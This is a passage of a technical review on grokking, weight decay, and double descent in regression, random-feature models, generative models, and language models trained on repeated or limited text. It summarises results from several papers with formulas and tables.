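*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) reported that its transformers did not grok modular addition without weight decay or some other regularisation. Later experiments found that regularisation is not always necessary. Kumar and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on modular addition using plain gradient descent without weight decay, and it grokked while its weight norm increased. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports the same result for addition and subtraction with a different optimiser.

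Networks can also generalise differently even when their norms fall along nearly the same path. *Deep Grokking* (2024) showed this with two networks of the same depth trained on different amounts of data. A falling norm is therefore neither necessary for grokking nor a reliable sign of it.

These cases are evidence against *Omnigrok* as a general theory of grokking. They are weaker evidence against its account of large starting weights with weight decay, which both the timing and the fixed-norm experiments support. Lyu and colleagues add that weight decay affects how sharply test accuracy rises. Without it, their network still generalised eventually, but test accuracy rose gradually. The accounts based on learning speed, described earlier, don't require the norm to change.

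### Slow norm reduction under small weight decay

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that training with very small weight decay separates into a fast phase and a slow one. They study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If F is the training loss, the weights follow

dw/dt = −∇F(w) − γw.

As γ goes to zero, the weights first move as if there were no weight decay, until they reach a set of minima of the training loss. After a time of order 1/γ, they drift along that set in the direction that reduces the norm fastest.

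The theorem needs three main conditions:

- The training loss must be smooth, which excludes networks of rectified linear units.
- The weights must stay bounded when there is no weight decay. This excludes classification tasks in which the network can separate the classes perfectly, because its weights then keep growing.
- The minima must form a smooth surface, and the loss must curve upwards at no less than some fixed rate in every direction that leads off it.

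A regression with two weights shows both phases. Suppose the only training example has input (1, 1) and label 2, so any two weights that add up to 2 fit it exactly. If the weights start at (5, 1), the fast phase takes them to (3, −1). In the slow phase they are (1 + δ, 1 − δ), where the training data do not determine δ. It shrinks as 2 exp(−γt), and the weights approach the minimum-norm solution, (1, 1). Because only δ decays exponentially, the norm falls from 3.16 toward 1.41 rather than toward zero.

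The theorem concerns optimisation and does not imply that test loss improves. In this example, with independent features of variance 1, the outcome depends on the true weights:

| True weights | Test loss at norm 3.16 | At norm 2 | At norm 1.41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (3, −1) | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The same training run can make test loss fall steadily, follow a U-shaped curve or rise steadily. Lyu and colleagues deliberately produced a steady rise, which they named "misgrokking". They trained a simple network whose output is linear in the input. Its test accuracy reached 100%, then dropped to nearly 50% after much longer training with weight decay.

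Boursier and colleagues argue that a smaller norm often does help, and they show this in matrix completion, the task of filling in missing entries of a table. The true 20 × 20 table had rank 3, meaning that three patterns made up all of it, and the model was given half the entries. The model soon produced a complicated table that matched those entries exactly but had large errors in the rest. In the slow phase, all but three of its patterns faded, and the model recovered the true table.

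They also state that, to the best of their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. Kumar and colleagues had already reported grokking under these conditions, in a network that learned a quadratic function while its weight norm rose. The two results may be compatible, because Kumar and colleagues describe the early fit to the training data as imperfect, and an imperfect fit leaves a gradient that keeps changing the weights.

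The behaviour the theorem describes seems to occur even when its conditions are not met. Boursier and colleagues trained a network of 100 rectified linear units, which the theorem excludes, on 10 points from a curve made of three such units. Training loss fell to nearly zero almost at once. The norm then declined slowly, and by about time 100,000 the network's irregular first fit had become a much simpler curve with a far lower test loss.

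## Language models trained on limited text

Ordinary language-model pretraining shows little sign of double descent, because a typical run passes over its text about once and never comes close to fitting it exactly. When text is scarce and a model sees it many times, test loss can rise with training time and with model size. In models trained mostly on repeated text, test loss has fallen, risen and then fallen again during training. There is much weaker evidence for a second fall as model size increases.

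### One pass and many passes

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict each one from those before it. Its loss is the cross-entropy. A loss of 3.43, for example, means the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 0.03. At the interpolation threshold, the model would give every token in its training text a probability near 1. Text is too unpredictable for the model to do this without memorising it.

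A language model trained for a single pass over its data has little chance to overfit. It predicts each passage before training on it, so its training loss is almost the same as its test loss. Developers also commonly follow a rule from the 2022 Chinchilla scaling study and train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which keeps the model small relative to its data.

That rule is getting harder to follow. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by 3% a year. The obvious response is to train on the same text more than once.

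The first few repeats help nearly as much as new text. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* with a linear regression that has many more examples (N) than features (d). K passes over the N examples give the same loss as one pass over a fresh dataset about K times larger, as long as K is well below log N. As K grows, that factor levels off at a multiple of log N. In the early passes the model has not finished learning from its data, so another pass helps as much as new examples would. Eventually the excess loss settles at about σ²d/N, the error of the ordinary least-squares fit with noise variance σ², and only new examples can lower it further. In the study's language models, repetition also stayed useful for more passes when the dataset was larger.

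In that regression, extra passes stop helping but do no harm. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) analyses random-feature models, in which extra passes can raise test loss when the model has about as many parameters as the dataset has examples. Early in training, the loss falls almost as if every example were new. If the two numbers are equal, test loss later grows with the square root of training time, even without label noise. If they differ, the growth stops. The transformers in the paper, trained on 10 to 100 million tokens, reached their lowest test loss after 9 to 14 passes and then got worse. Larger models reached their minimum in fewer passes.

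### Repeating a small part of the text

The translation transformers of 2019 had already shown a peak in test loss, but the finding for language-model pretraining goes back to *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* by Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022). They trained every model on 100 billion tokens. In one set of runs, 90% of the tokens were unique and the other 10% came from repeating a small subset, so more repeats meant a smaller subset.

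The damage was greatest when a medium-sized subset was repeated a moderate number of times, and small when a large subset was repeated a few times or a tiny one a great many times. For a model with 800 million parameters, the worst case was about 100 repeats of 100 million tokens, which raised its loss nearly to that of a normally trained model with 340 million parameters. Around the peak, training loss on the repeated subset approached zero, so the model was crossing an interpolation threshold for the subset while still far from one for the full text. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that memorising the subset takes up a large share of the model's capacity.

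When repeated text made up 90% of the training data, the test loss of some 800-million-parameter models fell, rose and fell again during training. At 50%, a long plateau replaced the rise.

They also report double descent in model size, but in a looser sense, because the dip in performance is relative to the usual trend. With 1,220 repeats, models of 10 to 100 million parameters performed like normal models 0.55 times their size, while a model with a billion parameters performed like one 0.8 times its size. Effective size therefore rises from 5.5 million to 55 million to 800 million parameters, so test loss can fall throughout as models grow.

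Average loss can also understate the damage from repeated text. When 3% of the training text was repeated the most harmful number of times, models did as well on test loss as normal models 1.15 times smaller. But they did only as well as normal models three times smaller when copying a paragraph that had already appeared several times in their input.

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, ran a similar experiment with token budgets based on the Chinchilla rule. They again drew 10% of the tokens from a repeated pool, and trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters. At every size, test loss was highest at an intermediate number of repeats, where it was typically about 3% higher than in a run without repetition. This peak was at about 1,400 repeats for the smallest model and 155 for the largest.

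Three per cent sounds minor, but loss falls slowly as computing power increases. At its peak, the largest model did only as well as a run without repetition would do on 67% of the computation. That figure depends on a curve fitted to six runs, so it is approximate. The formula for the location of the peak,

worst number of repeats ≈ 2.31 × 10¹⁰ · (parameters)^(−0.96),

falls below one repeat at about 60 billion parameters, so it cannot hold for very large models.

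Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduce the peak in a linear regression whose labels contain no random noise. The model sees only some of the features, and the hidden ones act as noise. Copies of an example share the same hidden features, so their errors add up instead of averaging out. The training set has some unique examples and some that appear r times each. If the hidden features carry a total signal of 1, the test loss is 1 plus the trace of

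(U + rD)⁻¹(U + r²D)(U + rD)⁻¹,

where U and D are the sums of xxᵀ over the unique examples and over one copy of each repeated example. Suppose the model sees 100 features and trains on 9,000 unique examples plus 1,000 rows reserved for the repeated pool. The formula then gives roughly:

| Distinct examples in the pool | Copies of each | Loss above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.037 |
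| 1 | 1,000 | 0.019 |

A single example with 1,000 copies distorts the fit strongly, but only along one of the 100 directions, and it can add at most about 0.01 to the loss. Ten examples with 100 copies each distort ten directions, and 100 copies are still enough to do harm.

Unlike the peak in model size, this peak has no first descent before it. As repeats increase at a fixed amount of computation, the loss rises from the start and then falls.

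### Repeating the whole training set

Kim and colleagues trained language models on repeated passes over an entire training set of 200 million tokens of web text, to find how low the test loss could go with unlimited computing power. Their models had 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They set weight decay to the usual 0.1 and tuned the learning rate and the number of passes separately for each size.

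The 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one. The curve shows no second descent, but it ends at this higher point. The rise could be the right arm of a U or the near side of a double descent peak, and only training larger models in the same way could show which.

The rise is small. In their appendix, Kim and colleagues report losses for the two models that are within about 0.02 of each other, and the loss of a tuned 300-million-parameter model varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.008. Because of a default setting in their software, the largest model had 16 layers, while the 600-million-parameter model had 24. The largest model was slightly worse even on 1.6 billion tokens, where overfitting should be much weaker, so its shape may explain part of the gap.

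Two other results point to overfitting. When every model made exactly four passes over the data, training loss fell steadily as model size increased, but test loss still rose. Stronger weight decay also made the largest model perform best.

### Much stronger weight decay

Kim and colleagues next tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of passes. They changed one setting at a time until no single change improved the model.

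| Parameters | Parameters per token | Passes at decay 0.1 | Best weight decay | Passes at best decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.75 | 8 | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.5 | 8 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3 | 4 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 7 | 4 | 3.2 | 8 |

With these settings, test loss fell at every step in size. It closely followed

loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of the model therefore roughly halves the distance to 3.43, compared with an estimated best of 3.75 for the standard recipe. The formula has three constants and only four model sizes behind it, so the fit is weaker evidence than the steady fall.

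The best weight decay for the two largest models is 3.2, which is 32 times the usual value of 0.1. The 1.4-billion-parameter model makes eight passes over its data, or about 6,400 steps, with a learning rate that starts near 0.001 and declines to zero. Over that run, a decay of 0.1 would by itself shrink the weights by about a quarter. A decay of 3.2 would shrink them by a factor of more than 10,000, so almost nothing would remain in the weights unless gradient updates kept restoring it.

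This matches the regression theorem that Kim and colleagues cite, in which a well-chosen λ removes the peak. The decay has to be tuned separately for each model size. When they gave every model a decay of 0.8, the best value for the smallest, test loss no longer fell steadily as models grew.

The experiment used models with normalisation layers and set the strength of weight decay without fixing the weight norm. The results therefore directly support the theory of regularisation, but only indirectly support a U-shaped curve of test loss against weight norm.

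Averaging several models works too. Kim and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models, averaged together, would reach a loss of 3.34, below the 3.43 limit for a single model of any size. With half the weight decay and twice the passes for each member, the estimate falls to 3.27. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, four averaged models had a loss 0.16 lower than one model of twice the width, for the same amount of computation. Their theory for squared error divides the loss of E averaged models into

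shared error + (variance between models)/E.

In the random-feature model, only the variance keeps growing late in training. Averaging the members of an ensemble directly reduces variance, which may be why each member can overfit more without hurting the ensemble.

### Scaling laws with and without a U

The usual scaling law for language models has no term for repetition. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, a model with N parameters that makes R extra passes over D unique tokens has the loss

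E + A/N^α + B/(D(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/D.

The first three terms are the usual law, with repeated tokens counted as new. The last term is zero in a single pass and grows with repetition and model size. The law was fitted to hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters and 16 passes. In the most detailed version of the law, each further pass does more damage than the one before.

If R and D stay fixed, one term of this law falls as N grows and another rises without limit, so the predicted loss is always U-shaped in model size. The law cannot produce a second descent, and Lovelace and colleagues list double descent among the things it leaves out. Its good fit is therefore not evidence of how models behave beyond the range they tested.

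In some of their test runs, with 250 million tokens and the usual weight decay, a model with 700 million parameters reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 22.91 in five passes over the data. A model with 3 billion parameters reached 23.13 in two passes, despite using twice the computation. The larger model has 12 parameters per token, more than Kim and colleagues' largest model, and there is still no sign of a second descent. But the two models made different numbers of passes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

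Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty P by about 70%. With the stronger decay, a 1-billion-parameter model reached 20.34 using the same amount of computation as the 3-billion-parameter run. In a single pass over the text, however, the stronger decay gave a higher loss at every budget, so the usual 0.1 is a reasonable choice when text is plentiful.

In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tuned weight decay for each model, as Kim and colleagues had, and trained on as little as 100 million tokens. Strong decay lowered the loss of a model with 257 million parameters from 3.88 to 3.42. They then added a second training task, predicting the next token with a random share of the input tokens hidden, which makes it harder for the model to rely on the exact wording of a memorised passage. The added task lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317 for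 a model with 1.4 billion parameters, or 14 per token, but by only about 0.006 for one with 72 million. This fits the idea that larger models have more overfitting to remove.

In the scaling law of Xu and colleagues, loss always falls as the model grows, so the curve has no U. A shortage of text still raises a large model's loss more than a small one's. This law is compatible with that of Lovelace and colleagues, who hold weight decay fixed as the model grows, while Xu and colleagues use the best value at each size.

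### The argument that double descent rarely matters

Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar, who also worked on the 2023 study of forests and effective parameters, argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that double descent is an "edge case", a result that challenges intuition but does not feature prominently in practical applications. It appears when researchers measure complexity by parameter count, which may be a poor measure. Researchers no longer expect it under appropriate regularisation, including early stopping. Jeffares and van der Schaar write that explaining such a result in isolation "may be no more useful than solving a puzzle".

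They still see value in studying double descent as a test of broader theories. Work on it has led to practical methods, such as setting learning rates layer by layer, and to new measures of model complexity. They think its larger contribution has been to make researchers reconsider memorisation, the bias-variance trade-off and how a model can fit noise without much harm.

Their main evidence about language models, the absence of double descent in scaling studies, applies to training on abundant text. Regularisation need not explain that absence, since a single pass over the data already keeps models away from the interpolation threshold. Kim and colleagues point out that one of the cited studies, Kaplan et al. (2020), also found that loss eventually rises with model size when the data are fixed.

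The argument is weaker for limited text, because when training data were repeated, the usual weight decay was far too low and an intermediate amount of repetition wasted up to a third of one model's computation. But the problem in most of these experiments is overfitting, and the remedy, better-tuned regularisation, is the one Jeffares and van der Schaar would expect. The theory of double descent was useful in the way they recommend, since it predicted that larger models would keep improving once each had the right amount of regularisation. That advice holds whether or not a second descent lies beyond the largest models tested, which are all small compared with current commercial systems.

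## Data and models that give several peaks or none

In *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*, Hubinger claims that double descent is "highly universal" in modern deep learning. This could mean that it happens in many settings, in every setting of some stated kind, or always.

Researchers have observed double descent in many settings, from linear regression to image classifiers and translation models. *Spherical Boltzmann machines* (Tulinski, Cocco and colleagues, 2026) lists later reports of it in generative adversarial networks, autoencoders and other generative models.

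Double descent does not always occur. Hubinger's post noted that a network too small to fit its training data has no double descent over training time, and the ResNets trained on clean CIFAR-10 had no peak as width grew. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* adds that scaling studies of vision transformers and language models generally show no double descent.

For regression without a penalty, a theorem comes close to proving that a peak must occur in every setting of a specified kind.

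### A minimum loss at the threshold

Holzmüller (2020), in *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression*, considers linear regression on p features, which can be any fixed or random function of the inputs. The fit uses no penalty and takes the minimum-norm solution when p exceeds the number of examples n. The theorem assumes independently drawn examples and three further conditions:

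- The label noise has variance of at least σ² at every input.
- The features have finite mean squares, and no feature is a linear combination of the others.
- The n × p matrix of training features has full rank, so the model can fit any labels exactly once p reaches n.

Noise alone then adds an expected test loss of at least

σ²p/(n + 1 − p) when p ≤ n,

σ²n/(p + 1 − n) when p ≥ n.

At p = n, both formulas give nσ². With 500 examples and σ² = 1, the bound is 500 at the threshold but only about 1 with 250 or 1,000 features. Unlike the earlier formulas for regression, this bound holds for any n and p and does not require independent features. The features could be powers of a single number x, such as 1, x and x².

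To prove the bound for p ≥ n, we can rescale the features so that every direction has a mean square of 1, because this can only reduce the error from noise. To fit one example's label without disturbing the others, the model can use only the part of that example's feature vector that lies outside the span of the other n − 1. The example adds its squared label error divided by the squared length of this part, which averages p + 1 − n. An average of reciprocals is never less than the reciprocal of the average, so each example adds at least σ²/(p + 1 − n) on average.

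The rank condition holds for polynomial features and random Fourier features of continuous inputs. It also holds for deep networks with smooth activation functions, such as sigmoid or tanh, when only the last layer is trained and the other layers keep their random weights. It can fail for rectified linear units. If all the weights and inputs are positive, a network of these units is linear and has no more independent features than inputs.

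Better features cannot lower the noise error much. With 15 examples and 30 features, the lower bound on the noise error is 0.94σ², while Gaussian features give 1.07σ² and points spread evenly over a sphere give 1.00σ². Holzmüller trained neural networks to produce features that minimize the noise error, and the results supported the conjecture that no features have a lower noise error than the points on the sphere. At the threshold, the bound is far too low for Gaussian features, because their expected loss there is infinite.

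The theorem guarantees a high loss at the threshold when the noise is substantial, but it does not guarantee double descent, because it sets no upper limit on the loss elsewhere. The loss may rise from the first feature onward. The theorem also does not cover networks that train all their layers, which Hubinger's claim was about.

### Placing peaks by choosing the features

*Multiple Descent* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) fixes the number of examples, n, and adds features to a linear regression one at a time. Up to the threshold of n features, the expected loss never falls, because the features already included always carry the whole signal. From n + 8 features onwards, suitable feature distributions can produce any sequence of rises and falls in the loss.

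Adding a feature to an overparameterised fit shrinks the other weights, because the new feature fits part of the training labels. But the new feature's own weight contains label noise, which adds error to new predictions.

Suppose the only training example has features (1, 1), the true weights are zero and the label is pure noise, e. The minimum-norm weights are (e/2, e/2), so at a test input of (1, 1) the squared error is e². Now add a third feature, with a value of 0.5 in the training example:

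- If its test value is 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, the average squared error falls to 0.80e².
- If its test value is 10 or −10, the average rises to 5.73e².

To lower the loss, Chen and colleagues add a Gaussian feature with a small variance s. The benefit is roughly proportional to s and the harm to s², so the benefit outweighs the harm when s is small enough. To raise the loss, they add a feature whose values cluster around −μ, 0 and μ, with probability ⅓ each. Sometimes every training value is near 0 and the test value is near μ, so making μ larger can raise the expected loss by any amount.

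These very large rises depend on rare training sets. With 10 examples, only one training set in 59,049 has all its values near 0, so a single experiment would almost never show the effect. The construction also requires the signal to be absent or weak compared with the noise. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such complicated curves rarely appear in practice.

They conclude that the U-shaped curve and the double descent curve are "not intrinsic properties of the model family". Even with the same data, adding the features in a different order can change the curve, much as changing how parameters were added moved the peak in the forest experiments.

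Holzmüller's bound limits this freedom near the threshold. With 100 examples and σ² = 1, no choice of features that meets the conditions can bring the expected loss below 11.1 at 108 features. At 1,000 features the bound is only 0.11, which is low enough to allow extra peaks.

### Two peaks with different causes

Several peaks can also appear without specially designed features. *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting* (d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli, 2020) studies random-feature models whose inputs have d components. Each of the p features applies an activation function such as tanh to a random combination of those components. The labels are a linear function of the input plus noise, and the fit includes a small ridge penalty.

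With d = 100, p = 1,000 and noise variance five times the signal variance, test loss peaks at about 100 examples and again at about 1,000. The name "triple descent" refers to these two peaks, although the loss usually does not fall before the first one, at n = d.

A tanh feature behaves like a linear function of the input plus a remainder that acts like random noise. The linear part depends on only d numbers, so the data determine it least reliably at n = d, as in ordinary regression. The remainder has p independent directions and causes the peak at n = p. The linear share depends on the activation function. It is 0 for the absolute value, 0.5 for rectified linear units, about 0.92 for tanh and 1 for a purely linear function. A larger share strengthens the peak at n = d and weakens the one at n = p.

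The two peaks respond differently to changes in the experiment:

| Change | Peak at n = d | Peak at n = p |
|---|---|---|
| No label noise | disappears | remains |
| Averaging ten models | almost unchanged | shrinks |
| Stronger penalty | almost unchanged | shrinks |
| Less training | already present | not yet formed |

The peak at n = p remains without label noise because the random choice of features also adds variance. The peak at n = d persists under a stronger penalty because the nonlinear remainder already acts on the linear part like a ridge penalty. But these experiments used fixed penalties, and the theorems on tuned ridge regression suggest that choosing the best penalty at each n would remove this peak too.

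At n = d, the model has ten times as many features as examples, so this peak lies well inside the overparameterised range. The weight norm peaks at n = p but not at n = d, so replotting the loss against the norm should not remove the peak at n = d. The resulting curve would not be a single U, just as the two-direction ridge example still had two valleys when plotted against weight norm.

d'Ascoli and colleagues found the same two peaks in fully trained networks with three layers of weights, which learned noisy labels produced by another network. The peak at n = p formed later because it comes from very small singular values, and gradient descent is slow to learn the corresponding directions.

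The peaks can be less clear with real data. Random features of small MNIST images still gave both peaks, but networks trained on CIFAR-10 had a broad region of high loss below n = d. With tanh units, that region contained two separate peaks, probably because the image data vary much more in some directions than in others.

The random-feature model can also have no peak. With a linear activation function and ten examples per input component, test loss only fell as features were added. Such a model can only represent linear functions of the d inputs, however many features it has.

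### A checklist for temperature maps

Klishin and colleagues, who reconstructed sea-surface temperatures from a few sensors, give practical conditions for a peak. They tested all 16 combinations of four choices: careful or random sensor placement, full maps or maps simplified to the model's 100 patterns, noisy or exact readings, and least squares with or without regularisation.

With regularisation, the error fell steadily in all eight cases. Without it, the error spiked in six. In the other two, the readings were exact and the maps contained only the 100 patterns, and the reconstructions were perfect from 100 sensors onwards.

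Klishin and colleagues describe the cause of a spike as a "pathological signal" entering an "amplifier". The signal is anything the model cannot represent, whether measurement noise or detail outside the 100 patterns. The amplifier is a very small singular value. According to their flowchart, the two together are enough to cause a spike without good regularisation.

Careful sensor placement delays the amplification but does not prevent it. Each sensor has a list of 100 numbers that give the strength of each pattern at its location. Sensors work best together when their lists are at right angles to each other, but no practical dataset has 100 locations that meet this condition. Even a good placement method therefore runs out of sufficiently different locations at around 100 sensors. With plain least squares, the error was lower at about 80 sensors than at slightly more or slightly fewer.

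Whether a peak appears depends on more than the number of sensors. In a second test, on a simulated wave equation, three well-placed sensors reconstructed three patterns with no visible peak, but six sensors and six patterns produced a peak. Holzmüller's theorem does not rule out the result without a peak, because it assumes randomly drawn examples and these sensors were placed deliberately.

### A generative model with two thresholds

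Tulinski and colleagues derive exact conditions for double descent as the strength of a penalty changes. Their model is energy-based, meaning it assigns an energy to every possible data point and generates low-energy points most often. The data points x lie on a high-dimensional sphere, and the energy is −½xᵀWx, where W is a matrix of weights. They train a "student" model on two samples from a "teacher" model of the same kind, which favours one direction with strength ω*.

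The penalty on W has strength γ, and a second setting, η, controls the randomness in training. As η grows without limit, training settles on the single best W. The error is the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is high when the student generates points that are improbable under the teacher or have too little variety. It differs from an average loss on new data, but it also measures how well the student has learned.

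For ω* = 3 and η = 2, the formulas give:

| Penalty γ | Divergence per dimension |
|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.405 |
| 0.26 | 0.378 |
| 1.67 | 0.526 |
| 5 | 0.476 |
| no limit | 0.451 |

The peak is at γ = 2 − 1/ω*, where the penalty becomes strong enough to stop the student from favouring any direction in the samples it generates. Beyond that point, the divergence per dimension is

(ω* − 1 − ln ω*)/2 + 1/(4γη).

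The first term is the divergence of a student that generates points evenly over the sphere, regardless of the data. The second term comes from random unevenness in W, which a stronger penalty reduces. The second descent therefore ends at a model that has learned nothing, and in this example that model is worse than the one at the first minimum. The second descent in model size, by contrast, can produce the best model.

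The first descent occurs only if ω* is above 1 + 1/√2 (about 1.71) and η is above a threshold that depends on ω* (about 0.7 for ω* = 3). If either condition fails, the curve has no minimum before the peak's location and so no double descent. As η goes to infinity, the second descent flattens into a horizontal line.

The effect depends on restricting the data to a sphere and would not occur in a Gaussian model with the same form of energy. Tulinski and colleagues also found double descent in γ in a restricted Boltzmann machine trained on financial data and in networks trained on simulated magnets. Those experiments support the general shape of the curve but not the exact thresholds.

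### Conditions and shapes

In this table, "noise" includes any part of the signal that the model cannot represent, and "exact" means that a formula gives the fully trained weights.

| Source and quantity increased | Noise | Penalty | Features | Training | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holzmüller, examples or features | at every input | none | full rank, any variances | exact | high loss at n = p if noise is substantial |
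| Chen and colleagues, features | yes | none | chosen one at a time | exact | no fall up to n, then any pattern from n + 8 |
| d'Ascoli and colleagues, examples | strong | small | partly linear | complete | peaks at n = d and n = p |
| d'Ascoli and colleagues, examples | none | small | partly linear | complete | peak at n = p |
| d'Ascoli and colleagues, examples | strong | none or small | learned by a network | stopped early | peak at n = d |
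| d'Ascoli and colleagues, features | any level tested | small | purely linear | complete | no peak |
| Klishin and colleagues, sensors | yes | none | 100 patterns, steeply falling variances | exact | peak at about 100 sensors or earlier |
| Klishin and colleagues, sensors | with or without | well chosen | the same 100 patterns | exact | no peak |
| Tulinski and colleagues, penalty | finite η above its threshold | varied | one direction, ω* above 1.71 | complete | double descent |
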